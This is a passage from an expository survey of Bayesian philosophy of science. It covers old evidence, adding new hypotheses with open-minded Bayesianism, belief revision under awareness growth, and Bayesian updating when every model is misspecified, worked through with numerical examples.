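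In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that standard Bayesianism seems to forbid this. A piece of evidence confirms a theory if conditioning on it raises the theory's probability. But an agent that has already conditioned on E has a credence of 1 in E, so P(E) and P(E | T) both equal 1 for any theory T. In that case Bayes' theorem gives

P(T | E) = P(E | T) P(T) / P(E) = P(T).

Learning the same fact again changes nothing, so old evidence cannot confirm a new theory.

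One group of replies follows Daniel Garber, who proposed in 1983 that the discovery that the theory implies the old evidence is what confirms it. Einstein already knew Mercury's orbit, but he had to work out that general relativity accounted for it. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no reply of this kind can succeed and that classical Bayesian theory already has a straightforward answer. Wenmackers and Romeijn are more sympathetic, but they object that a recent version of Garber's approach assumes that the agent already has a credence in the new theory. Standard Bayesianism has no rule for how the agent first acquires that credence.

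On their account, evidence confirms a hypothesis only relative to a list of rivals. If the only rival to a careless kitchen is a careful one, the five positives raise the probability of a careless kitchen from 0.5 to nearly 1. Once contaminated strips are on the list, the same results lower it from one third to 0.0003. The inspector also has to change her record from five infected dishes to five positive strips. An agent that stores its interpretations without the raw data cannot make this correction.

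This explanation depends on the retroactive prior, so it works for the vocal and hybrid agents but not for a silent agent that chooses its new credence directly. Critics of the retroactive method call it double counting, because the agent uses the data first to think of the hypothesis and then to support it.

### Dynamic incoherence

Adding a hypothesis also breaks a rule that standard Bayesians always obey. If a standard Bayesian now gives A a probability of 0.2 supposing E, it will give A a probability of 0.2 after learning only E. An agent that violates this rule is dynamically incoherent.

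The inspector violates it. Before she tests anything, her credence that a sixth strip would be positive if the first five were is about 0.2, because five positives would convince her that the kitchen is careless. After she sees five positives and forms her new suspicion, her credence is 0.9997. A gambler could exploit this change with a ticket that pays $1 if the sixth strip is positive, with a full refund unless the first five are. She would sell the ticket for 21 cents at the outset and buy it back for 99 cents after the fifth positive. A gambler who foresaw her change of mind could therefore make 78 cents whenever the first five strips were positive, and would lose nothing otherwise.

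If the inspector's credences were conditional on her list containing the truth, she never contradicted herself, because 0.2 and 0.9997 are credences under different suppositions. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, note that statisticians often work this way, assessing probabilities within a model that they do not claim is true. They quote Colin Howson, who replied "so what?" to the complaint that such probabilities are inconsistent over time. This defence fails once the inspector sells the ticket, because she then relies on the conditional credence as if it were unconditional. She could have protected herself by refusing to trade tickets on a result that both of her hypotheses made very improbable, since that result was the most likely to make her doubt them.

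Wenmackers and Romeijn admit that an agent may eventually have to state its absolute commitments, and that their account covers only what to believe supposing the agent's current list of theories contains the truth. To decide whether to close the restaurant, the inspector needs to know how probable it is that the kitchen is careless, and she can't get that from the ratio of 3.2 million to 1.

### When false hypotheses keep coming

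When realizability holds, a standard Bayesian agent's predictions are guaranteed to merge with the truth, with probability 1 according to the true hypothesis. In the weak form of merging, the agent's probability for the next observation converges to the true probability. An open-minded agent starts without the true hypothesis but may add it later. Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether the guarantee holds after the agent adds it.

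The guarantee holds if only finitely many hypotheses arrive after the true one, because the agent then eventually becomes a standard Bayesian whose hypotheses include the truth. If new false hypotheses keep arriving forever, the guarantee can fail.

The silent agent fails most easily. Suppose that each observation is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and that the agent's list already includes this true hypothesis. Somebody keeps proposing new hypotheses on which the next observation is certain to be 0, and the agent gives each one a credence of 0.3, as its rules permit. Even if all its remaining credence is on the truth, its probability for a 0 is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. The next few observations will probably refute the proposal, but another one follows, so the agent's probability for a 0 never settles at 0.1. Repeatedly exceeding 0.1 by any fixed margin would also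 prevent convergence.

Choosing priors instead of posteriors does not solve the problem, because people can tailor a hypothesis to data they have already seen. If the true hypothesis gives each digit a 0.9 chance of being 1, its likelihood after nine 1s and one 0 is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.04. A hypothesis that predicts exactly the observed sequence has a likelihood of 1, so a prior of 1 in 200 gives it a posterior above 0.1. After 90 1s and ten 0s, such a hypothesis would need a prior of only 10⁻¹⁵ to reach a posterior above 0.1.

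Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the hybrid agent can also fail, although it seems safer because it takes every new prior out of a limited reserve. If the catch-all has a definite prior, the agent might give the first new hypothesis half of the reserve, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. In their example the truth is a fair coin, and each new hypothesis fits all past tosses perfectly, makes one biased prediction about the next toss and then agrees with the truth. If a reserve of 0.25 remained after the agent added the truth, the tenth new hypothesis has a prior of 0.25 × 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.0002. But every toss since the ninth arrived has roughly halved the likelihoods of all the older hypotheses, including the true one, while the tenth has lost nothing because it was written to fit those tosses. If there have been 20 such tosses, the tenth has more than 99% of the agent's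 credence when it makes its biased prediction. Later hypotheses have smaller priors, but they can still gain most of the credence if they arrive after longer intervals.

This is surprising because the true hypothesis never loses its prior probability. But the convergence theorem applies to an agent whose predictions all come from one prior, which a dynamically incoherent agent doesn't have. Its past predictions came from the hypotheses it had at the time. A hypothesis tailored to the past data would have predicted that data perfectly, but it contributed nothing to the agent's predictions because nobody had formulated it yet.

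The example describes a very credulous agent. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge that scientists normally look for new hypotheses only when the existing ones fit badly, and a fair coin whose tosses look fair gives them no reason to look. But data from a true hypothesis sometimes look odd by chance, and an agent that never stops looking will find some false hypothesis that fits them better. The result shows that holding back probability for new theories does not by itself protect an agent from this.

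### Giving no credit for past data

Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is to treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did. They borrow the idea from research on combining forecasters' advice, in which a forecaster who abstains gets the same score as the group. They multiply together the probabilities the agent gave to each past observation just before it occurred, and use the product as the new hypothesis's likelihood on all the past data, whatever the hypothesis actually implies about them. The hypothesis's posterior therefore equals its prior when it is introduced, and it can gain credence only by predicting later observations better than its rivals.

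They call this agent forward-looking and prove that it merges with the truth, in the weak sense, once somebody has formulated the true hypothesis. The main reason is that the agent now limits the total credence it transfers to new hypotheses. If successive new hypotheses receive a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and so on of the agent's credence when they arrive, they reduce the credence in the true hypothesis by at most 42%, however many there are. The proof covers any fixed procedure for generating hypotheses from data and assigning credences to them. It is not yet known whether the agent's predictions about the whole future also merge with the truth.

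Under this repair, old evidence no longer confirms new theories, although open-minded Bayesianism was meant to explain how it does. The inspector's two original hypotheses jointly gave five positives a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the contaminated-strips hypothesis gets this likelihood instead of 1. Its posterior therefore equals its prior of one third, and the careless-kitchen hypothesis has the other two thirds. One more positive strip would raise the probability of contamination to 0.71, and five more would raise it to 0.9994. The inspector can test five more dishes, but scientists in some fields cannot repeat their observations. A forward-looking physicist in 1915 would not have counted Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity.

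The repair treats the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated like one that simply lists the results so far, though only the second is suspicious. An agent could separate them by giving each new hypothesis the prior it would have given before seeing the data. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records of 100 coin tosses, and one can tailor a hypothesis to each. Someone who would have treated all these hypotheses alike could not have given any of them a prior above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which cancels the factor of 2¹⁰⁰ by which the tailored hypothesis fits its record better than a fair coin does. The inspector could instead estimate the prior for contaminated strips from how often batches go wrong, and then count the five positives in full. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using such base rates but do not require it, and Sterkenburg and de Heide's theorem does not cover an agent that uses them. An agent may also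 find it hard to ignore the data when setting a prior for a hypothesis that the data suggested.

### How much to reserve

One of Earman's two objections to shaving off is that each new theory can draw only on what earlier theories left in the catch-all, so late ones have "not much of a fighting chance". Wenmackers and Romeijn answer that this cannot happen as long as τ has no definite value, because a humble agent may imagine it as close to 1 as it likes. But an indefinite reserve also sets no limit on the prior the agent may give a new theory. If τ is 0.2, for example, the inspector cannot give contaminated strips the same prior as her other two hypotheses, because each of those already has 0.4. If τ has no value, nobody can say whether equal priors are allowed. Sterkenburg and de Heide therefore treat the reserve as a definite number. They consider Earman's worry the lesser danger, since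 in their examples the late hypotheses gain too much credence. A low prior is a small handicap when the evidence is strong. If contaminated strips had begun with a millionth of the prior of a careless kitchen, ten positive strips would have put them ahead.

Any particular probability for the catch-all is hard to justify. Shimony thought that experience supports a fairly high credence in it, because science is difficult, but he declined to give a figure. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree with his refusal, because scientists judge a theory's prior by comparing it with other theories, and the catch-all has no content to compare. The best alternative is to estimate the probability from a track record. An inspectorate that has investigated thousands of kitchens could count how often the explanation was missing from the original list, and that might make 1% a well-founded estimate. Fundamental physics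 has had too few changes of theory for such a count.

The philosopher Paul Teller raised a similar difficulty in an exchange with Shimony. He objected that no argument about method can settle in advance whether seriously proposed hypotheses are more likely than others to be near the truth, because that is a factual question. Shimony conceded that experience has to help define a serious proposal, roughly as one made in circumstances that have produced good hypotheses before. But drawing conclusions about future theories from past successes requires a long extrapolation. Shimony defended it on the ground that someone who wants knowledge of the world has nothing to lose by extrapolating and possibly much to gain. This is a good reason to give serious new proposals a chance, but it does not determine whether an agent should reserve 5% or 50% of its probability for them.

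Even with a justified reserve, the agent would still lack the catch-all's likelihood. The inspector's credence ranged from 0.016 to almost 1 even though her reserve was exactly 1%. She can at least check whether her answer stays much the same for every value of x from 0 to 1, and treat a large change as a warning. Her answer is stable when one strip in five is positive but not when all five are.

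Earman also objected that shaving off does not describe scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically different from anything the old framework could express. Wenmackers and Romeijn's catch-all contains every probability function over the observations that the agent can already describe. The inspector's observations are sequences of positive and negative strips, and "contaminated" can enter her reasoning because it implies something about such sequences. Similarly, a caloric theorist could have reserved probability for an unknown theory of how thermometers behave near a cannon borer. But some new concepts also change what an agent can observe or record. The inspector's catch-all covers only strip results, so if she lacks the concept of a DNA sequence, it has no place for hypotheses about the DNA sequence of the bacteria. Wenmackers and Romeijn regard such changes as more radical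 than the ones they model, and leave open whether an agent could begin with a set of possible observations rich enough for every later theory.

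## Extending beliefs when a new possibility comes into view

When the food inspector thought of contaminated strips, she gained a new explanation for results she could already describe. An agent can also think of an outcome it had overlooked, or learn to draw a new distinction. Philosophers and economists call all such changes awareness growth, which means becoming able to consider a new possibility. Conditioning gives no guidance in these cases, because the agent had no prior credence in the new possibility.

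### Expansion and refinement

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. A filmgoer does not know what is on tonight, but she thinks it will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy. If it then occurs to her that the film might be a drama, she adds a possibility that is incompatible with the old ones (expansion), because her list was incomplete. If she instead realises that her enjoyment will depend on how difficult the language is, she splits each old possibility into an easy and a difficult version (refinement), because her list was merely too coarse.

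### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose the filmgoer's credences are 0.5 in a thriller, 0.3 in a comedy and 0.2 in a romance. She then thinks of dramas and gives them a credence of 0.1. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, named the ratio-preserving rule that Wenmackers and Romeijn's agents follow, and defended it for expansion and refinement alike. If P is the agent's credence function before the discovery and P⁺ the one after it, then for any two incompatible old possibilities A and B with positive credence,

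P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

The filmgoer's old credences therefore shrink by a tenth, to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The rule does not determine how much credence the new possibility should receive.

The rule gets its name because it resembles Bayes' rule run backwards. Conditioning removes possibilities and scales up the credences in the rest proportionally. This rule does the reverse, adding possibilities and scaling down the credences in the existing ones. If the filmgoer later learns that the film is not a drama, she divides her remaining credences by 0.9 and is back at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

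In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so their credences must add up to 1. If their ratios stay the same, the credences do too. The filmgoer's credence of 0.5 in a thriller stays at 0.5, and she only has to divide it between thrillers with easy language and thrillers with difficult language.

Supporters see the rule as extending the caution of conditioning, which changes only the credences that the evidence affects. Merely thinking of dramas seems to give the filmgoer no reason to favour thrillers over comedies. The philosopher Richard Bradley argued similarly in 2017 that finding one's categories too coarse is no reason to change one's credences in them. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They require the agent's preferences, conditional on the old possibilities, to stay the same. For example, suppose the filmgoer prefers a bet on a thriller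 to an equal bet on a comedy, with both bets called off if the film is anything else. Thinking of dramas should not reverse her preference.

### When the discovery bears on the old possibilities

Steele and Stefánsson reply that a new possibility can be relevant to the comparison between old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He now thinks an affair is less likely relative to their simply being good friends, and this change in the ratio does not seem irrational.

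They also give an example of refinement. When the filmgoer notices that some films have more difficult language than others, she remembers that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and has probably picked a film with easy language. She associates easy language with thrillers, so her credence in a thriller rises. Suppose that thrillers and comedies were the only options and that she gave each 0.5. If she now gives easy language a credence of 0.8, and thinks a thriller has a probability of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult, her credence in a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

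A defender could split the change into two steps. The filmgoer first becomes aware of language difficulty and keeps her ratios, then learns something that alters them. Steele and Stefánsson consider this artificial because nothing happens at the second step for her to learn from. They also reject the suggestion that she is only correcting careless reasoning, because although she already knew about the owner, she could not have drawn the inference without the new distinction.

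Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, presents a more damaging pair of cases. In one, a guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower. He knows that Bob, a tenant, shares the flat with the landlord, and he gives each a credence of 0.5 of being the singer. Bob is the only tenant he has thought of, so his credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then he realizes there may be another tenant. If he keeps every ratio between his old credences, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the other tenant gets a probability of zero. A more natural response is to keep Bob and the landlord equally probable and let the probability of a tenant rise, for instance to 2/3 if he gives each person a credence of 1/3.

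In the companion case, an onlooker is about to see a fair ten pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. Her credence is 0.5 in heads, 0.5 in tails and 0.5 in a lion. She then discovers that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If she copied the guest, she would keep heads and the lion equally probable. Giving Stonehenge 0.1 would then leave 0.45 for each of them, and tails would rise to 0.55 merely because it can carry two pictures. She should instead keep heads and tails at 0.5 and take the 0.1 from the lion.

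The two cases have the same structure. Heads corresponds to the landlord, the lion to Bob, and tails to a tenant, and the initial credences are identical. A rule based only on these credences and the logical relations between the propositions cannot give the right answer in both cases.

Mahtani's explanation is that agents have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A guest on a first visit to what looks like communal housing would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished. Mahtani thinks such dispositions, which may even amount to credences, determine how the old ratios should change. This account works well for the tenant and coin examples, but Mahtani does not try to extend it to radically new concepts. It is hard to see what disposition a caloric theorist could have had towards entropy.

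Pettigrew's *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (2022) offers a different kind of counterexample. Someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics has a credence of 1/3 that she is a liberal, 1/3 that she is a centrist and 1/3 that she is a conservative. He then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks this person may reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, as he would have done had he known about them from the start. His credence that Jan is a liberal would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

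This example is less convincing than Mahtani's. If political scientists had distinguished ten kinds of liberal, the same reasoning would give a credence of 10/12 that Jan is a liberal, even though nobody would have learned anything about how common liberals are. Pettigrew replies that the usual hierarchy of political labels is no better a guide, since movements compete to have their position recognised as a major category. That is a reason to distrust the original credences of 1/3, but not evidence that counting the finer labels improves on them.

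### What could justify a rule

Pettigrew also asks whether the standard arguments for conditioning support any rule for awareness growth. Some of these arguments show that planning to condition has the highest expected value. An agent cannot calculate the expected value of a plan for awareness growth, because the possibilities it has in mind do not specify what it will think of next. The expected-value arguments therefore do not rule out any response to awareness growth.

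According to betting arguments, an agent's present credence must be a weighted average of the credences it might adopt later, or a bookmaker could guarantee it a loss. But this allows strange plans. For example, an agent with a credence of 1/2 that Jan is on the right could plan to raise it to 7/12 if it discovers a distinction within the left, as long as it also plans to lower it to 5/12 if it discovers one within the right. In a talk on joint work with Steele, Stefánsson argued that rationality places surprisingly strict constraints on how agents can expect to respond to awareness growth they anticipate, though it hardly constrains how they actually respond.

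The remaining arguments use the agent's old credences to determine which new ones would be best. For a refinement, the best choice is to keep the old credences, as reverse Bayesianism requires. For an expansion, the old credences can't determine a best choice, because they were distributed over a list that the agent now knows to be incomplete. Pettigrew adds that even the result for refinements depends on the agent still trusting its old credences. Agents tend to lose this trust when they realise that they would have started with different credences had they known of the new possibility.

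This explains the difference between Mahtani's cases better than the ratios do. The guest reached 0.5 by dividing his credence equally among the people he could think of, so thinking of another person changes the calculation. The onlooker reached 0.5 because the coin is fair, and would have reached it whatever was engraved on the coin. An agent can often tell which of its credences a discovery undermines if it remembers why it holds them, but not if it has stored only the numbers.

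Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates the change in what an agent can consider from the extension of its credences to the new possibilities. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases call for a theory of how awareness changes before anyone can state a rule for extending credences. The guest, for example, first has to decide whether another tenant is an addition to "the landlord or Bob" or a subdivision of "a tenant".

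*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) shows that a slight doubt about the prior is enough to break the rule. Suppose an agent gives 90% weight to a prior on which a claim has a probability of 1/2, and 10% to one on which it has a probability of 2/3. The agent adopts whichever prior has the most weight, so its credence in the claim is 1/2. It then becomes aware of a second claim. The first prior can be extended to the new claim in many ways, and the agent divides the 90% equally among ten of them, giving each 9%. The second prior has one extension, which gets the full 10%. That extension now has the most weight, so the agent's credence in the first claim jumps from 1/2 to 2/3, even though each extension preserves the ratios of the prior it extends.

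The jump depends on the agent adopting only the most probable prior. If it averaged over its priors, its credence would be about 0.517 both before and after the discovery. Schipper still treats the example as a reason to generalise the rule, and suspects that the ordinary rule suits minor discoveries better than ones that transform how a person sees the world.

### Unforeseen evidence

People often learn of a new possibility and get evidence about it at the same time. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) describes a patient with credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in diseases A, B and C. The doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient had no credence in C2, so he cannot condition on its absence.

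Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, has two steps. The patient first extends his old credences to the new distinction without changing any of them, and then conditions on the evidence in the usual way. If he divides C equally, C1 and C2 each receive 1/8. Excluding C2 leaves 7/8, and dividing by this gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as probable as B, because the evidence rules out no part of either, but both are now more probable relative to C. The rule does not specify how to divide C, so his credence in A could be anywhere from 1/2, if he thinks C2 almost impossible, to nearly 2/3, if he thinks almost all cases of C are C2.

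The constraints disappear when each of the old possibilities leaves open whether the new evidence is true. Suppose the doctor instead describes a genetic marker that can accompany any of the three diseases, and says the patient has it. He may think the marker is common in A and rare in the others, or the opposite, and his old credences don't settle which. Extended Bayesianism then allows almost any new credences, as long as he keeps ruling out what he had already ruled out. Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the original theory so that discovering a new consequence can rule out states that the agent had thought possible.

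Extended Bayesianism does not accommodate Steele and Stefánsson's filmgoer. She received no evidence, so it requires her to keep her old credences, and a credence of 0.62 in a thriller would break that rule.

### Treating every discovery as a refinement

de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, denies that expansion is a separate kind of awareness growth. Someone receives a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems. On the standard theory, anyone with a credence in a proposition also has one in its negation, so the recipient already has a credence that the book is neither. If short stories then come to mind, the recipient can shave their probability off this catch-all, as with a new scientific theory.

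Steele and Stefánsson object that an agent can understand "something else" only if it grasps the full set of possibilities from which the known ones are subtracted. De Canson answers that people can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to list what falls under it. For example, someone given a book by a lover of experimental literature may be confident that it is neither a novel nor poems. Conversely, a layperson who hears the names of two theories in physics may not understand either, even though neither is a catch-all like "something else".

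The reply shows only that some catch-alls deserve a definite credence. The food inspector is still uncertain how well unknown hypotheses explained her five positive strips. The reply also doesn't restore reverse Bayesianism, because language difficulty changed the filmgoer's ratios even though that case was a refinement from the start.

### Representing what one cannot name

A person can believe that there is something they have not thought of, which economists call awareness of unawareness. Karni and Vierø (2014 draft, published 2017) extended their theory to agents who expect to discover consequences that they cannot now imagine and that may not exist. They show how an agent's choices can reveal how likely it thinks such a discovery is and how good or bad it expects the consequence to be. Both matter, for example, to a patient deciding whether to pay extra for insurance that covers diseases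 nobody has yet described.

*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) gives a logical model of the same idea. The agent considers possible states of the world, each with its own vocabulary. Some vocabularies contain only propositions the agent understands. Others also contain "shadow propositions", placeholders for claims the agent cannot articulate. An agent that is unsure whether its concepts are complete gives some probability to both kinds of state.

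When the agent becomes aware of a new proposition, it discards the states that have no placeholder for it. In those that remain, it replaces a placeholder with the new proposition, or considers several replacements if it is unsure which placeholder fits. It then rescales its probabilities. If it had given no probability to states with enough placeholders, the model does not constrain its new beliefs.

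Discovering a new possibility gives the agent another reason to change the ratios between its old probabilities, because the discovery is evidence that its concepts were incomplete. In Halpern and Piermont's example, an agent sees a colleague do something questionable and concludes that the colleague is irrational. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that it has thought of everything relevant. If it has, the probability that the colleague is rational is 0.1, and if it has not, the probability is 0.6. The agent's credence that the colleague is rational is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. When the agent becomes aware of a consideration it had missed, it rules out having thought of everything, and its credence rises to 0.6 even before it learns whether the new consideration is true.

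The model requires the agent to have views about how an unnamed claim relates to the claims it can name, not just a vague suspicion, because each placeholder is true or false in each state that contains it. People may have such views about a colleague's hidden reasons, but they are less likely to have them about the concepts of a future physics.

### The chance that the next item is of a new kind

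An agent can sometimes put a number on the chance of novelty without describing what it might find. Suppose a naturalist is catching beetles in an unfamiliar forest. She cannot have credences in particular species that she has never heard of, but she can have one in the proposition that the next beetle will belong to a kind she has not caught before. A simple rule gives this a probability of

a / (a + n),

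where n is the number of beetles caught so far and a is a positive number expressing how much novelty she expects. With a = 2 and n = 8, the probability is 2/10, or 0.2. The probability that the next beetle belongs to a known kind is the number of that kind already caught, divided by a + n. If her eight beetles include five of one kind, two of another and one of a third, these have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

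In *Predicting the Unpredictable Under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022) traces the version with a = 1 to Augustus De Morgan in 1838 and the general version to the population geneticist Warren Ewens in 1972. The rule works like repeated draws from an urn that starts with a single black ball of weight a. When the naturalist draws the black ball, she returns it and adds a ball of a new colour with weight 1. When she draws a coloured ball, she returns it with another of the same colour.

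The rule rests on a symmetry assumption called partition exchangeability. The naturalist has no names for the kinds in advance, so she can record only which catches were of the same kind. Under this assumption, two records are equally probable if they contain the same number of kinds caught once, the same number caught twice, and so on, regardless of the order of the catches. With a = 2, for example, the probability that the second beetle matches the first and the third is of a new kind is 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/6. The probability that the second is of a new kind and the third matches the second is 2/3 × 1/4, which is also 1/6.

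The formula requires more than symmetry. If the chance of a known kind can depend only on its own count and n, and the chance of a new kind only on n and the number of kinds found so far, the result is a rule with two parameters, a and α. With k kinds found, the chance of a new one is (a + αk) / (a + n), where α lies between 0 and 1. When α is above 0, the chance of a new kind for a given n rises with the number already found. For the naturalist's three kinds, α = 0.5 would raise it from 0.2 to 0.35. Setting α to 0 gives the simple rule, in which only n matters. The value of a also matters a lot in small samples. Under the simple rule, the chance of a new kind after eight beetles is 0.11 if a is 1 and 0.56 if a is 10. Schipper shows how to infer both parameters from a person's choices between bets, but this measures the person's expectations and does not show that they are right.

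Both versions satisfy reverse Bayesianism. If the ninth beetle is of a new kind, the simple rule changes the probabilities of the two most common kinds from 5/10 and 2/10 to 5/11 and 2/11, but their ratio is still 5 to 2. Schipper also proves that partition exchangeability alone does not imply reverse Bayesianism.

Schipper's own examples are research projects and new technologies, and he suggests that the symmetry may be justified if each round of research follows the same procedure. A naturalist collecting beetles can meet that condition more easily, because she can set the same trap in the same forest every night, and it matters little which species she catches first. The order in which scientific theories appear depends on their content. Einstein, for example, could hardly have proposed general relativity before anyone had developed the geometry it uses. Scientists also look harder for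 a new theory when the current one is failing, so the chance of finding one depends on more than past counts.

It is also unclear what n should be for theories. Each beetle is one draw, but a draw for theories could be a year of research, an article or a serious proposal, which give very different values of n. Even when n is clear, the rule gives only the probability that something new will turn up, not its effect on earlier beliefs. A new theory of heat may show that the caloric scientists thought they were measuring never existed, whereas another species of beetle leaves the naturalist's earlier identifications intact.

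## What Bayesian updating learns when every model is false

Until somebody thinks of a better theory, an agent has to work with the theories it has, even if it believes they are all false. Statisticians call this the M-open case, a term José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced in 1994. Bayes' rule still gives a posterior, and mathematicians have known since the 1960s how that posterior behaves as data accumulate.

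### Convergence on the best-fitting model

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) studies an agent's posterior, its credences after conditioning on data, without assuming that any of the agent's models is true. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting models, those with the smallest KL divergence from the true process.

The reason is a law of averages. For independent observations x₁, …, xₙ, the agent's odds between models A and B satisfy

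log odds = log prior odds + Σ log [p_A(xᵢ) / p_B(xᵢ)].

The average of the terms in the sum converges to D_B − D_A, the difference between the two models' divergences from the truth. The odds in favour of the better model therefore grow roughly like e^(n(D_B − D_A)), and the prior soon stops mattering.

Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, and an agent considers only 0.3 and 0.8, with equal credence in each. The divergences are

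D(0.3) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.192

D(0.8) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105.

After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds for a heads probability of 0.8 are about 6,200 to 1. The agent is almost certain of a false hypothesis and predicts heads far too often.

The agent could easily have become confident of the other hypothesis. With 55 heads, the odds would have been 11 to 1 in favour of 0.3, and with 65 heads, about 440 million to 1 in favour of 0.8, although both results are common for this coin. In roughly a quarter of runs of 100 tosses, the agent favours 0.3, the worse of its two hypotheses. With 1,000 tosses, this happens in about one run in 200.

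If two models fit equally well, the agent may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, and the two hypotheses are that its probability of heads is 0.3 or 0.7. The odds for 0.7 are then 7/3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference keeps swinging between positive and negative, reaching larger values in both directions over time, so the agent keeps alternating between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other. Berk showed that convergence can fail in this general way, and *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does converge on a single point.

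Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters. Their main conditions are that the prior puts enough weight near the best-fitting model and that the set of models is not too complex. They also show that a statistician who fits a flexible curve and wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed can still learn the right curve. What an agent learns from a false model therefore depends on which part of the model is false. These theorems assume that the agent's actions do not affect the data.

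### Intervals of the wrong width

Bayesians often report a 95% credible interval, a range that they believe contains the parameter with probability 0.95. If the model is true and the sample is large, such intervals also contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains why this no longer holds when the model is false. The interval then centres on the best-fitting value, but its width depends on how much the data would vary if the model were true, rather than on how much they actually vary.

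For one parameter and n observations, the two variances are approximately

variance of the posterior = 1 / (nH)

variance of the estimate across repeated studies = J / (nH²),

where H measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at the best-fitting value and J measures how much its slope really varies from sample to sample. In a true model J equals H, so the variances match. Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich variance, because with several parameters it places J between two copies of the inverse of H.

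The gap is large for the coin that repeats its previous result with probability 0.9. An agent that considers every possible chance of heads, but treats the tosses as independent, has H = 4 at the best-fitting value of 0.5, while long runs of heads and tails raise J to 36. After 1,000 tosses, the agent's 95% interval extends 0.031 on either side of its estimate. It should be three times as wide, and intervals this narrow contain 0.5 only about half the time. If the coin repeated itself with probability 0.1, the interval would instead be three times too wide.

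More data narrows the interval without correcting it. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, fitted a straight line to noisy data from a sine curve, using 15, 50 and then 250 observations. The band of plausible lines steadily narrowed, although no straight line can follow the curve.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

The simplest remedy is to learn more slowly. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w, usually below 1:

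π_w(θ | x) ∝ π(θ) × p(x | θ)ʷ.

Here π(θ) is the prior credence in parameter value θ. Setting w to 1 gives Bayes' rule, while an agent with w = 0 ignores the data. For the coin that tends to repeat itself, w = 1/9 gives the interval the right width. The agent then treats 1,000 tosses as if they were 111 independent ones, which would provide about the same amount of information about the long-run share of heads.

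A model with several parameters may need a different correction for each, which Jewson notes a single w generally cannot provide. A fixed w also delays false certainty without preventing it. With w = 1/2, the odds favoring a chance of 0.8 are 79 to 1 after 100 tosses, instead of 6,200 to 1, but they reach about 10¹⁹ to 1 after 1,000 tosses.

Statisticians have proposed several ways of choosing w from the data. Peter Grünwald's SafeBayes lowers w when the posterior predicts badly. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson's coarsened posterior conditions on the weaker claim that the model would produce data close to those observed. It is approximately a tempered posterior with w = α/(α + n), so the data never count for more than α observations. With α = 50, the odds for 0.8 would level off near 79 to 1, so the agent would keep some doubt but still predict heads with probability 0.79.

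### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Tempering changes how fast the agent learns, but the agent still moves towards the model with the smallest KL divergence, which may not be the one it wants. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, let the agent choose its own target. It specifies a loss l(θ, x) that measures how badly θ does on observation x, and updates by

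π(θ | x) ∝ π(θ) × exp(−w × l(θ, x)).

They derive this rule by treating the choice of new credences as a decision. The agent picks the distribution ν that minimises

(average of w × l(θ, x) under ν) + KL(ν, π).

The last term penalises moving far from the prior. Bissiri and colleagues require coherence, meaning the agent must reach the same credences whether it updates on two observations together or one after the other. They prove that, within a broad class of penalties, only KL divergence satisfies this requirement. If the loss is −log p(x | θ) and w is 1, the result is Bayes' rule.

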